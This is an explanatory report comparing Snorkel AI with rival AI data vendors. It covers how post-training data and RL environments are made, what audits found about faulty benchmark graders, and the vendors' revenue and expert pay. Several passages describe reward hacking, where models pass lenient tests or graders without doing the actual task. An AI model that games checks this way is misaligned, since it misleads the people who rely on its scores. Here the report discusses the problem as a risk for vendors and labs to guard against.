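# Snorkel AI's competitive position among AI data vendors

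## What AI labs buy, who sells it and how Snorkel entered the market

Snorkel AI is a Californian company that makes data for training and testing AI models. Researchers from Stanford University founded it in 2019, and for its first years it sold software that banks, insurers and government agencies used to label their own documents. In 2025 it turned to selling finished datasets. Many of its customers are now frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples of frontier labs. In that market Snorkel competes with Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor, Turing and Labelbox. All six are data vendors, which supply labs with data that people have written or checked.

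AI labs buy from data vendors mainly for post-training, the stage that shapes how a model answers and acts, and for testing the trained model. They need little human labeling for pre-training, the earlier stage in which the model learns from enormous amounts of raw text.

### What a lab orders

Example answers are the simplest product. A person writes an instruction and a good response to it, and the lab trains the model to imitate the response, a method called supervised fine-tuning. For an agent, a model that carries out a job over many steps, the example is a trajectory, which records the commands and edits that led to the finished job.

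Preference judgments take less writing. An annotator reads two responses to the same question, picks the better one and explains why. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the lab uses many such choices to train a second model to predict what people prefer, then trains the main model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The method's weakness is that people judging at a glance can prefer the worse response. Edwin Chen, Surge's founder, has complained that voters on a public leaderboard reward formatting and emojis over accuracy, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm.

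A rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an answer, makes the judgment more explicit. Deutscher (2026), in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*, notes that a rubric for a programming task can run to several pages because it has to cover every security and performance requirement on the code. Either a person or a second model can apply the rubric, and using a model is much cheaper across thousands of answers.

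Reinforcement learning (RL) environments are simulated workplaces or programs in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which builds tools for RL training, describes an environment in *RL Environments at Scale* (2025) as a reusable combination of tasks, an agent harness and rewards. The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools and returns the results. The model doesn't need to be shown how to do a task, as long as there is a way to check whether it succeeded.

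Labs also order private test sets, because questions from a public test can leak into training data, and a high score may then reflect memorized answers. A private set can still be sold to more than one lab. Snorkel AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the ready-made Snorkel Data Series as non-exclusive, so competing labs can buy the same tasks, and a lab that wants a test of its own has to commission one.

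### A coding order from request to use

A lab whose coding agent runs commands without checking whether they worked might ask a vendor for tasks that an agent with this habit will fail. Snorkel AI's *Introducing the Snorkel Agentic Coding Benchmark* (2026) attributes many of Gemini 3 Pro's errors to this habit. That Google model, which has since been replaced, had a runtime error rate of 28.9% and a filesystem error rate of 19.3%.

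The lab and vendor first agree on a taxonomy of tasks and a few examples of good ones. The vendor sends samples, revises them until they fit the lab's purpose, and only then scales up production. The two also settle who builds the verifier, the test or grader that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Snorkel AI offers to supply the whole verification layer, or to deliver tasks with reference solutions to a lab that prefers to write its own verifier.

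An expert then writes a task, such as repairing a program that no longer builds after an update to one of its components. In Snorkel's format, the task comes with a sandbox (an isolated computer environment containing the code and tools), a reference solution that a person has validated, unit tests that check the repaired program's behavior, and a rubric. The rubric covers both the final output and the steps the agent took. The steps matter because an agent can ignore error messages and still pass the tests by luck.

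The instruction sets out requirements but leaves the method open, which makes the tests harder to write. They will fail correct work that took another path if they follow the reference solution too closely, but if they are too loose, the model can pass without doing the job, which is known as reward hacking. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at labs and environment startups for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* and found that reward hacking was a top concern.

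Before delivery, experts check that the task can be solved in its sandbox and that the software it depends on works, since otherwise a failure would not be evidence about the model. Deutscher reports that when two reviewers score the same response differently, the rubric is usually inconsistent, and Snorkel revises it. Snorkel also runs current models on the task and assigns it a difficulty tier based on how often they succeed. Models have little left to learn from a task they all solve, and a task that none of them ever solves is no more useful for reinforcement learning, because there is never a success to reward.

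The lab can use the delivered tasks as a test. Snorkel's public benchmark has 100 such tasks, with a time limit of up to 30 minutes per attempt. At its launch in January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 58%, Gemini 3 Pro 51.6% and GPT 5.2 49.4%. Snorkel calls the metric Pass@5, which normally counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. That would give whole percentages on 100 tasks, so these scores look more like an average over 500 attempts, and a buyer comparing vendors' results would want to ask Snorkel how it calculated them.

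The lab can also train a model on the tasks. The agent attempts each task many times, the verifier scores every attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the higher-scoring behavior. The lab can keep the successful attempts as example answers for supervised fine-tuning as well. Snorkel markets the same environment for all of these uses, but a task is no longer a fair test of a model that has trained on it, so in practice the lab has to reserve some of the tasks for testing. Orders can run to tens of thousands of tasks, with surcharges for rushed work. Snorkel updates its ready-made sets every quarter as models improve.

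### Why demand moved from crowds to experts

TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* recounts that early in the AI boom, vendors such as Scale hired contractors in poorer countries for fairly simple labeling jobs. Two technical changes reduced the value of that work. Models began to learn mostly from unlabeled text, and their answers became good enough that people without training in the subject could no longer reliably improve on them. An annotator can mark the cars in a photograph without a degree, but finding the mistake in a competent-looking contract or refactored codebase takes a practicing lawyer or software engineer.

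Even simple labels sometimes required knowledge that crowd workers lacked. According to Contrary Research, Surge relabeled a Google dataset of Reddit posts sorted by emotion in 2022 and judged 30% of the original labels severely wrong. Annotators in India had labeled a sarcastic post about cold McDonald's food as love. Surge sells labeling meant to avoid such errors, so its count is not neutral, but the example is plausible.

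The move to agents pushed demand further in the same direction. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, say the labs are intent on scaling the computing power they use for reinforcement learning. That computing power is of little use without tasks to train models on. Math and coding came first, according to Barber and Denain, probably because their results are easy to check. Growth has since spread to office work such as navigating Salesforce, filing reports and working with spreadsheets. Writing a realistic task of that kind requires someone who knows the job, and sometimes real materials from it. For example, Mercor has advertised for startup chief technology officers who can authorize access to a substantial production codebase, and it told TechCrunch that a few had accepted.

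In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's speaker describes a "giant transition away from the low-skilled crowdsourcing era" toward the world's best engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers. Mercor is a vendor that supplies these experts, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. A lab's decisions about its own staff are better evidence. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI laid off at least 500 annotators while shrinking its team of generalist tutors, and said it was hiring for roles across domains, according to Business Recorder's *Musk’s xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025).

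Review and labeling still make up 40–50% of Snorkel's data work, according to the notes to an interview with its chief executive, Alex Ratner, on the podcast Chain of Thought. Much of the change has been in who does the labeling and how difficult the material is.

### The rival vendors

Scale AI started in 2016 as a labeling company and built two platforms, Remotasks for computer vision and Outlier for language models. It sells labs training data and model evaluation, and has expanded into RL environments for tool use and computer use, according to Sacra's *Claude Code and Codex Power Programmatic Evals*. Meta has owned 49% of Scale since June 2025.

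Edwin Chen founded Surge AI in 2020 after struggling to get good human-labeled data at Twitter, Google and Facebook. Surge recruits annotators and experts through a subsidiary, Data Annotation, and has sold labs each of the products described above. Contrary Research reports that by August 2026 Surge was marketing RL environments as its biggest product.

Mercor began in 2023 as a hiring platform that used AI to match workers with jobs. It now finds credentialed experts for labs and builds tests and RL environments with them. This change must have begun before Meta invested in Scale, because Mercor names deep research, a type of agent that labs had released by early 2025, as its first big project. Contrary Research dates the change to after the investment.

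Turing also began in recruitment, matching companies with software engineers from 2018. OpenAI hired it in 2022 to help train Codex, a model that writes code, and Turing moved from placing developers to AI training. It sells labs annotation and evaluation done by developers, and has more recently added RL environments and training for agents outside coding.

Vanian (2021), in *This hot startup is now valued at $1 billion*, already listed the data labeling startup Labelbox among Snorkel's competitors. According to AIM Research's *Snorkel AI Bet on Expert Data, But Can They Keep Up?*, Labelbox's selling point is customized data made by people, while Snorkel's is automation.

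Contrary Research sorts the firms now competing for AI labs' spending into expert marketplaces, such as Surge, Mercor and Turing, and newer specialists that build only RL environments, such as Prime Intellect and Mechanize. Snorkel, which came to the market from the software business, appears in neither group.

### How Snorkel went from software to datasets

Ratner joined the Stanford AI Lab as a doctoral student in 2014, expecting to work on better algorithms. According to *How Snorkel’s Obsession with Data Fuels Its Success in Enterprise AI*, published by Greylock, a Snorkel investor, people from across the campus soon came with a different problem, which was labeling data. Genomics researchers, for instance, had to label thousands of patient records before they could train a model. Contrary Research dates the start of the project that became Snorkel to 2015.

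Ratner and his adviser, Christopher Ré, proposed asking experts for their rules instead of their labels. A radiologist would describe the signs of cancer in an X-ray, such as a blob in one place or a jagged edge in another, instead of marking thousands of X-rays "yes" or "no". Software then applied many such imperfect rules at once and estimated how reliable each one was, a technique known as weak supervision. The researchers reported that in a project with Stanford Hospital, labeling that had taken person-years took hours. Ratner called it "almost insulting" to make experts label 10,000 items by hand, as quoted in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Spin-Out Snorkel AI Solves a Major Data Problem* (2020).

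Snorkel AI was founded in 2019 and came out of stealth in July 2020 with Snorkel Flow, a commercial version of the system. Major banks used it to extract and classify information from legal documents. An undated Microsoft partner sheet lists two top US banks and several government agencies among Snorkel's customers, and Snorkel has named BNY, the insurer Chubb and the US Air Force. According to Vanian, Ratner pitched in 2021 to large companies that did not want contract or outsourced workers labeling their data by hand, partly because regulated firms worried about privacy.

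Snorkel's present business reverses much of that pitch. Snorkel now relies on tens of thousands of human experts to write tasks, Deutscher reports. With Snorkel Flow, it provided software to customers whose own staff supplied the knowledge. To sell a finished dataset, Snorkel has to find the experts and check their work itself, as Surge and Mercor were already doing.

Snorkel AI's statements imply different dates for the change. In May 2025 the company announced the "general availability" of Expert Data-as-a-Service, which delivers datasets made by its experts. Snorkel presented it mainly as a product for enterprises on its existing platform, but said that leading developers of language models were already ordering datasets for reasoning and tool use. In September 2026 Ratner wrote that the company had launched its "new data-as-a-service offering nearly a year ago", which points to about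 September 2025. Perhaps the May launch added a service to the software business and the autumn launch replaced that business. A growth figure counted "since launch" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which launch.

Snorkel's layoffs are consistent with the later date. Business Insider reported on September 19, 2025 that Snorkel had laid off 31 of its 240 employees as it shifted toward data-as-a-service, according to Job Ripper's summary, *AI training unicorn Snorkel AI just laid off 13% of its workforce* (2025). The cuts fell hardest on software engineering and mostly spared research.

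By June 2026 Snorkel AI said it did not sell labeling software. It also rejects the name "data vendor" and calls itself a "data lab", on the grounds that it publishes research on what makes data useful. It still has a business outside the AI labs, building custom agents for companies. OpenAI's partner listing, *Snorkel AI*, describes it as a firm that helps enterprises and government agencies use OpenAI's models.

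## How Snorkel and its rivals produce data, and the evidence on its quality

### From a model's weakness to a finished task

Snorkel begins a project by looking for work that current models do badly. Snorkel AI's *Scale AI competitors and alternatives*, an advertising page, describes five stages: the company defines the weakness, has experts write tasks and rubrics aimed at it, builds an environment if the work needs tools, runs models on the result, and uses their failures to plan the next batch. Ratner told Chain of Thought in April 2026 that most of Snorkel's data is valuable only if it exposes gaps in what models can do, and that customers sometimes pay only for data that does.

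Experts are bad at guessing where those gaps are, because tasks that are hard for a person are often easy for a model, and vice versa. Snorkel worked with Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, on a benchmark that used research tasks that might take a lawyer five to 15 hours. According to Ratner, even experts who can do such work can't reliably predict which tasks a model will fail, so Snorkel has to combine their ideas with evidence from models' attempts.

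Software and models help generate, select and check the tasks and environments, with an expert involved throughout. Ratner doesn't say how much of any step a model does alone, so outsiders can't easily tell how automated the process is.

Checking takes nearly half of production time. When two reviewers disagree, Snorkel treats it as a sign of a faulty rubric and rewrites the rubric. This test is sensible, but it misses mistakes that both reviewers make. For example, if a contract-review rubric leaves out the governing-law clause, two careful lawyers can apply it, agree and both give the wrong score.

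### How the rivals find people and check their work

Mercor's process still starts with AI software that screens people and matches them to projects. Its chief executive says the network has more than five million experts (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). In 2026 Mercor also bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practice in. An expert who knows accounting software, for example, can write tasks for a working copy of it instead of waiting for engineers to build one.

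Surge manages its annotators more closely. According to Contrary Research, applicants take tests that imitate the job, and once they start work, Surge monitors them with hidden quizzes, manual review and machine-learning software. Hidden quizzes, which are questions with known answers mixed in with the real work, are good for catching careless labelers but less useful for judging an original legal analysis, which has no answer key.

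Scale assigns language-model work to contractors through Outlier and also generates synthetic data, which is written by a model. Turing interviews software engineers, uses AI to match them to projects, and has a pool of more than 3 million developers. Labelbox recruits through its expert network, Alignerr.

The sizes of these networks are a poor guide to capacity. Snorkel's tens of thousands of experts are probably people who do the work, while Mercor's five million probably includes everyone who has signed up. The descriptions of the vendors' methods also come mostly from the vendors or from investors' research, and they cover intended procedures. Outsiders can't see how often a vendor skips a check to fill a large order on a tight deadline.

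### What weak supervision can and cannot do

Snorkel's original method was designed for questions with a fixed set of answers. Suppose three rules vote on whether a medical report mentions a complication. The rules are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely before any votes. The first rule votes yes and the other two vote no.

A majority vote gives "no". Weak supervision instead weights each vote by the log-odds of the rule's accuracy, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.386, 0.847 and 0.405 for the three rules. The most accurate rule's "yes" narrowly outweighs the other two rules' "no" votes, because 1.386 − 0.847 − 0.405 = 0.134, which converts to a probability of about 53% for "yes". Direct multiplication gives the same result, since the chance of these votes is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096 if the truth is "yes" and 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 =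 0.084 if it is "no", and 0.096 is 53% of the total.

In practice, the software has to work out each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree, without seeing any correct labels. In the example, the first and second rules agree on 62% of reports, the first and third on 56%, and the second and third on 54%. Doubling each rate and subtracting one gives 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. If the rules are independent, each of these numbers is the product of two rules' scores, where a rule's score is twice its accuracy minus one. The square of the first rule's score is therefore 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36. If the rules are better than chance, that score is 0.6, so the first rule is 80% accurate.

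The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose the third rule copies the second but flips its answer a quarter of the time. It is still right 60% of the time, but it now agrees with the second rule on 75% of reports. The same calculation then gives the second rule an accuracy of 100% and the first, which is actually the most accurate, only 62%. Ratner recognized early on that rules can have "arbitrary accuracies and correlations", and co-wrote several papers on estimating which rules depend on each other.

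The problem has returned now that labs and vendors use language models as judges. Models train on similar text and tend to share biases, such as favoring long answers, so five judges can agree and all be wrong. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate an answer's quality from the judges' shared biases, again without correct labels. The method reduced errors by up to 26.8% on 12 public benchmarks. Fred Sala, Snorkel's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper, so this line of research is still active and connected to the company.

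The mathematics of combining imperfect votes applies to only some steps of open-ended expert work. It still works for grading, because a rubric breaks the assessment of a 30-page legal memo into dozens of yes-or-no questions. It doesn't help anyone write the task or the rubric, and if every judge uses the same incomplete rubric, weighting their votes won't reveal what is missing.

The rubric's quality seems to matter more than the judge's. In a test on 100 pairs of answers, *RubricBench* (2026) found that a Gemini model picked the better answer 83% of the time with human-written rubrics and 54% with model-written ones, where guessing would score 50%. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) concludes that a bad enough rubric is worse than none. Both papers date from the first half of 2026, and newer models may write better rubrics. Still, the large gap supports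 paying experts to write the criteria even where models do the grading.

### What outside audits have found

Vendors keep their customers' datasets private, so the published audits cover public tests and training sets. The best-studied example with a vendor behind it is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that Scale and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released in 2025. That year FutureHouse, a research organization, used people and AI to check the exam's biology and chemistry questions against published literature. It found that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

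In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who made the exam, reported a lower figure for the exam as a whole, an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. They did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if it would take more than five minutes, which is very little time for questions at this level.

For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 exam questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted it eight times, and Alibaba's own reviewers made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. An ambiguous sentence was enough to fail a question, and the uncertain group includes questions that the reviewers lacked the expertise to settle, so the share of wrong answers can't be read from these counts. On the items with a faulty question or answer, eight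 leading models scored 30–40 percentage points higher after the repairs, so errors in the exam probably caused many of their earlier failures.

How the makers chose questions may explain part of this. They kept questions that leading models had failed, and a question with a wrong answer key passes that filter even when models answer correctly. Any vendor paid for tasks that models fail, as Snorkel sometimes is, faces the same risk and needs strong checks against it. The error rates don't carry over to Scale's paid work, because academics from many institutions submitted the exam's questions.

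The grader is the weak point in RL environments. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the official graders of six benchmarks on answers known to be right or wrong. One of the benchmarks was MCP-Atlas, Scale's test of how well agents use software tools, in which a single model judge grades all 500 tasks. When given the same input twice, the judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks, and it rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47.

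In Agents' Last Exam, which has a separate grading program for each task, at least 27 of the 82 programs tested accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. One checked five totals in a customer database but not which customer had made each purchase, so it gave full marks for assigning every transaction to "unknown customer". Another passed a medical survival analysis in which random numbers had replaced the survival times. The true count could be higher. The researchers tried to reproduce 70 suspected faults, but 31 of the results were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't earn full marks in their setup.

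Graders can also be too strict. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures and found that 23 (15.3%) were wrong verdicts or broken tasks. One task asked for the battery level of a machine that had no battery data. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a public training set, and concluded that 1,091 had tests that could reject correct work. Two AI models judged the tasks, and both confirmed 963 of these cases. The verdicts depend on the models' opinion of whether an alternative solution was reasonable, but each also required a concrete solution that the tests rejected.

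Lenient graders are a bigger concern for buyers than strict ones. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) summarizes research showing that a grader that makes random mistakes can still teach a model the right behavior, provided it passes good work more often than bad, but that a grader that consistently passes the same kind of bad work teaches the model to produce it. In one study, making half of the graders too permissive reduced the trained model's real ability by 7 percentage points. Leniency was also more common than strictness among the official graders that Zhang and colleagues examined.

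Expert review reduces these faults but does not eliminate them. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a well-known coding test, and discarded 68.3% of them. A later audit still found that 26 of the 500 tasks in the cleaned version accepted wrong solutions. A realistic goal for a vendor that promises quality is perhaps to beat this rate of about 5%, though it comes from a single test and counts only one type of fault.

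### When the seller also sets the test

Scale, Surge, Mercor and Snorkel all publish benchmarks. Surge had eight by August 2026 and combined them into a single score, the Tuesday Work Index. Mercor's APEX family covers agents, accounting and software engineering. Snorkel AI's *Mercor alternatives and competitors* compares APEX-SWE, which Mercor built with the coding-agent company Cognition, with Snorkel's own Senior SWE-Bench. APEX-SWE has 200 tasks, scored on whether the software works. Senior SWE-Bench, which Snorkel built with Princeton University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has 100 tasks, half of them private, and its scoring also considers whether the code is bloated and fits the project's conventions.

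A good benchmark shows that a vendor can find tasks that leading models fail, and outsiders can check the public part for faults, as they did with MCP-Atlas. It is weaker evidence of the quality of the data customers receive. A company can spend months polishing 100 tasks with help from university researchers. Ratner says Snorkel produces thousands of datasets and environments every week, and different people working to tighter deadlines may make those. A hard benchmark also doesn't show whether training on the vendor's data improves a model.

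Snorkel also supports other people's benchmarks. It launched its Open Benchmarks Grants in February 2026, committing $3 million, and had received hundreds of applications by July, when Snorkel AI (2026) presented the first projects. In October it raised the commitment to $30 million. Snorkel AI's *Open Benchmarks Grants* describes the support as expert data, engineering help and computing credits, so at least part of the committed sum is the value that Snorkel and its partners put on their own services. The page also shows four well-known benchmarks, including Agents' Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, that labs cited when they launched models in September 2026, but it doesn't specify what Snorkel contributed to each.

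The program has a commercial side. Snorkel AI's *Research Partnerships Manager*, a job advertisement, describes a role running the program's "go-to-market" work and turning research into "market presence". Snorkel AI's *Terms & conditions* allow the company to end a project's participation at any time and to use grantees' names in promotion. Two of the six steering committee members are Sala and Christopher Ré, Snorkel's co-founder. The page mentions Ré's link to Snorkel but lists Sala only as a professor at Wisconsin. Open Source For You's *Snorkel AI Unveils First US$3M Open Benchmarks Grant Cohort* names SlopCode Bench, which came out of Sala's university lab, among the first grant projects. The project may well deserve the money, but an independent committee could judge that better.

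The larger conflict of interest arises because a benchmark creates demand for data. Once labs compete on an accounting test, for example, they need accounting data, and the company that designed the test is well placed to sell it. Mercor's website lists "off-the-shelf data" for sale in the same menu as the APEX leaderboards. Foody names building public tests as the first step in a playbook for companies that train their own models, with Mercor supplying the data and evaluation. A vendor also knows the private questions, and could sell training tasks that resemble them without intending to cheat, because the same team writes both. Giving the private half of a test to an outside body would reduce that risk, as would publishing how much a vendor's training data overlaps with its tests.

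### Do research and automation set Snorkel apart?

Snorkel's comparison pages present the company as more research-driven than Scale or Mercor. One page compares Ratner's 6,977 academic citations with Foody's 16. The citations are reasonable evidence that Ratner knows the science of training data, but much of his research concerned labels with fixed answers, and none of it measures how many of Snorkel's current tasks have broken graders. Any competitor can also use his published methods.

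Automation distinguishes Snorkel even less. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to Foody. Surge uses machine learning to monitor its annotators, and has had models generate and label data for people to critique. Snorkel's five stages are sound practice, but a serious vendor would be unlikely to skip them. Its strongest claim is probably its experience with combining unreliable judgments. The founders did original research on this, and *CARE* continues it. Only Snorkel and its customers could know how much that experience improves the finished data.

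Nobody appears to have published an independent comparison of the vendors' datasets. A useful comparison would give several vendors the same specification and budget, have experts check samples without knowing who made them, and train a copy of the same model on each dataset. It would then compare the trained models on a test that none of the vendors had written. Contrary Research notes that most of Surge's customers also buy from its rivals, so labs could run such trials privately. If they do, their repeat orders are some evidence of quality, though they also reflect price, speed and how badly a lab needs data.

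### Will synthetic data replace the experts?

Ratner expects all useful data to need both people and automation. People alone can't produce enough of it or predict where models will fail. Models alone, in Ratner's view, can't fill their own blind spots. Ratner compares this to asking a student who knows nothing about Sumerian theology to write the curriculum for a course on it. Ratner told Chain of Thought that purely synthetic data works for distillation, in which a large model teaches a smaller one, but otherwise helps only a little. Snorkel sells the combination Ratner recommends, which gives Ratner a commercial reason to favor it, but Ratner's doubts about purely synthetic data also draw on almost 15 years of working on it.

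The student comparison applies better to training on example answers than to reinforcement learning, because a model can often check a solution it couldn't have found. A model might generate thousands of programming tasks it can't yet solve reliably, attempt each one many times and learn from the few successes, without an expert supplying the answers.

The technical obstacles to automating data production are shrinking. One has been that models invent tasks nobody can complete. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) added automatic checks when generating web environments, and found that 91.7% of a replayed sample of tasks could be completed. The share of tasks that the software wrongly marked as possible fell from 12.4% to 2.3%. Models are also taking over review, which takes up nearly half of Snorkel's production time. The SWE-Gym audit used two models for review work that once took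 93 developers.

Writing the grader is harder. Zhang and colleagues built a system that uses the model GLM-5.2 to write graders automatically, and it beat seven general-purpose alternatives on four benchmarks that grade by running code or checking results. But on Terminal-Bench, where tasks involve operating a computer by typed commands, its graders accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, so a lab that trained on those tasks would discard more than half of the correct work. A stronger model would probably do better.

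Synthetic data therefore seems likely to replace much of the human work first where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and much of coding. It will probably take longer in law, medicine or management, where experts are needed to supply the criteria and model-written rubrics have performed very poorly. Even there, experts may write fewer complete tasks and spend more time on rubrics and on reviewing model output. People who have done the job are still needed to notice when, for example, a simulated sales system looks nothing like the way a sales team works, even though every task in it can be finished.

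## Revenue, expert pay and working conditions compared

Snorkel and Mercor both announced new funding in the autumn of 2026, at valuations of nine to ten times their annualized revenue. In September, Snorkel raised $350 million in a Series E round led by Insight Partners and S32. The round valued it at $3.5 billion, up from $1.3 billion in May 2025. In November, Mercor announced a $750 million Series D at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Part of that money went to employees who sold shares. Mercor hasn't disclosed how much, so the company could have received well under $750 million in new capital.

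| Company | Latest valuation | Revenue figure | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel | $3.5 billion (September 2026) | $375 million (September 2026) | Annualized run rate, probably before expert pay | Deutscher |
| Mercor | $20 billion (November 2026) | Over $2 billion (June 2026) | Annualized run rate before expert pay | Riley; Contrary Research |
| Scale | $29 billion (June 2025) | $870 million (2024) | Revenue for a full year | Contrary Research |
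| Surge | $24 billion, a Forbes estimate (September 2025) | $1.2 billion (2024) | Revenue for a full year | Contrary Research |
| Turing | $2.2 billion (March 2025) | About $300 million (date unclear) | "ARR", see below | Contrary Research |
| Labelbox | No current public figure | No current public figure | | |

The two newest revenue figures come from the companies' chief executives, Snorkel's from a blog post by Ratner and Mercor's from a July post on X by Foody. 張 (2026), in *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元*, a Chinese-language article that draws on Ratner's interview with Reuters, reports that Snorkel's run rate was only about $20 million a year earlier. That is close to the $21 million obtained by dividing $375 million by 18, so Ratner's claim of growth of "over 18 times" since the launch of data-as-a-service probably counts from September 2025 and not from the launch in May.

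Surge's valuation is the least certain in the table because no investor has paid it. Chen started the company with a couple of million dollars of savings. In July 2025 Surge discussed raising up to $1 billion, partly so that employees could sell shares, and the talks reached a valuation of $30 billion. Contrary Research found no completed round as of August 2026. 張 says Surge has received outside capital but names no investor, amount or date, so Contrary Research's more detailed account is more believable.

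### Why the revenue figures mislead

A run rate scales revenue from a recent short period up to a full year. For a company growing as fast as Snorkel, it is far higher than actual revenue over the past year. If Snorkel's run rate rose at a steady percentage rate from $20 million to $375 million over twelve months, its revenue for those months was (375 − 20) / ln(375 / 20), or about $121 million. Actual growth was surely less smooth, but the $375 million still can't be compared directly with Scale's $870 million or Surge's $1.2 billion, which are actual revenues for 2024.

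Labs order data by the project, so a run rate can also fall quickly when a large order ends. Turing's "ARR" figure has a similar problem. The abbreviation can mean either annualized run rate or annual recurring revenue. The second term comes from software subscriptions, which customers renew by default, but few data projects are renewed that way.

The more serious difficulty is that much of the money goes straight to the experts. When a lab pays a vendor $100 for a task, the vendor may count all $100 as revenue and then pay $70 to the expert who wrote it. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) and Contrary Research both describe Mercor's revenue as gross, meaning that it includes the experts' share.

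A data vendor's gross revenue can be much larger than what it keeps after paying experts. Handshake, a college recruiting network that began selling expert data in 2025, reached about $1 billion in gross annualized revenue from its data business in 2026. It reportedly keeps about $300 million of that, or 30%, after paying experts.

If Mercor also kept 30% of its $2 billion in revenue, it would have $600 million left after expert pay, and its valuation would be 33 times that amount instead of 10 times total revenue. With the same share, Snorkel would have about $113 million left and a multiple of 31, so the two companies would still look alike. But if Snorkel keeps 50% and Mercor 30%, Snorkel looks much cheaper, with a multiple of 19 against Mercor's 33. If Snorkel keeps 30% and Mercor 50%, Mercor looks cheaper, with a multiple of 20 against Snorkel's 31.

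Neither company appears to have published the share of revenue it keeps, which would decide between these cases. Foody's announcement of the Series D gives no revenue figure. Ratner says that Snorkel earns healthy margins, according to 張, which suggests that it keeps a larger share than Handshake, but no figure is given. Snorkel also expects to make a profit in 2026. That would mean that the share it keeps covers its other costs, though a company with low other costs can make a profit on a thin margin.

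Even revenue after expert pay would favor the more automated vendors. Suppose two vendors each take $100 from a lab. One pays experts $70 and spends $5 on running models, while the other pays experts $50 and spends $25 on running models. The first has $30 left after expert pay and the second has $50, but both have $25 left after both costs. This matters for Mercor, which spends heavily on running models, and for Snorkel, which presents automation as its advantage. A prospective investor would want to see both costs.

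The figures do support a rough ranking by size. Mercor's gross run rate is more than five times Snorkel's, and in 2024 Surge and Scale each took in over twice Snorkel's current run rate. Snorkel has grown very fast, but it started from a small base, and other vendors are growing in the same way. According to Contrary Research, the expert marketplace micro1 went from $100 million to $500 million in gross run rate in the eight months to August 2026, having raised only $41.6 million. Demand from the labs probably explains much of the growth at all of these companies.

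### What the experts earn

A vendor keeps more of its revenue when it pays experts less, so a high margin that is good for investors can come from low expert pay.

Advertised rates are often good. As of August 2026, Surge's subsidiary Data Annotation offered $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance. Nieman Lab interviewed journalists recruited by Scale's platform Outlier, including one who was working close to full-time at about $35 an hour. Contrary Research contrasts Data Annotation's rates with $5 an hour at most competitors, which rely on workers in poorer countries. That comparison fits the older labeling business better than today's market for experts.

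Unpaid time can pull actual earnings far below the advertised rate. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, Outlier workers estimated their hourly earnings after counting all their unpaid work on the platform. A language worker in Portugal estimated about $4, a worker in the United States less than $5 and one in Germany $7, all below the local minimum wage. Another worker in Portugal attributed the difference to meetings, administration and training. These are a few people's estimates, and workers with a grievance are more likely to talk to a campaigning organization. But Outlier itself offered less than the minimum wage of £12.21 an hour in some British job advertisements, and warned that rates could be lower still during onboarding.

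Time limits have a similar effect. An anonymous Handshake trainer wrote in a review on the careers site Taro (2025) that Handshake capped the paid time for each task. Under such a cap, a trainer who is paid $100 for a one-hour task but needs two hours earns $50 an hour. The reviewer also did required but unpaid work, such as checking the project's instructions, which changed often. The reviewer added that fast workers could earn very high pay, so the system probably suits some people.

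Good hourly pay doesn't make the work secure. Four people who trained AI for Uber, which has moved into this business, told Business Insider that it paid more per hour than similar jobs they had held, but that scheduling was chaotic (Bitter, 2026, *High pay, chaotic scheduling*). Uber had recently let two of them go. At Surge, contractors have little recourse when the supply of tasks changes, according to Contrary Research. An expert who earns $100 an hour for three weeks and then waits two months for a project may be worse off than one with a steady job at $40 an hour.

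### Contractor status and the lawsuits

Data vendors generally treat experts as independent contractors. This spares the vendors payroll taxes, benefits, paid leave and severance, and lets them match labor costs to the work on hand. If courts decided the experts were employees, vendors would lose much of that advantage.

Workers have challenged their classification as contractors mainly in California. According to Clarkson Law Firm, which is suing Surge, state law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free of its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. The second condition looks especially hard for a data vendor to meet, because writing and checking data is its usual business.

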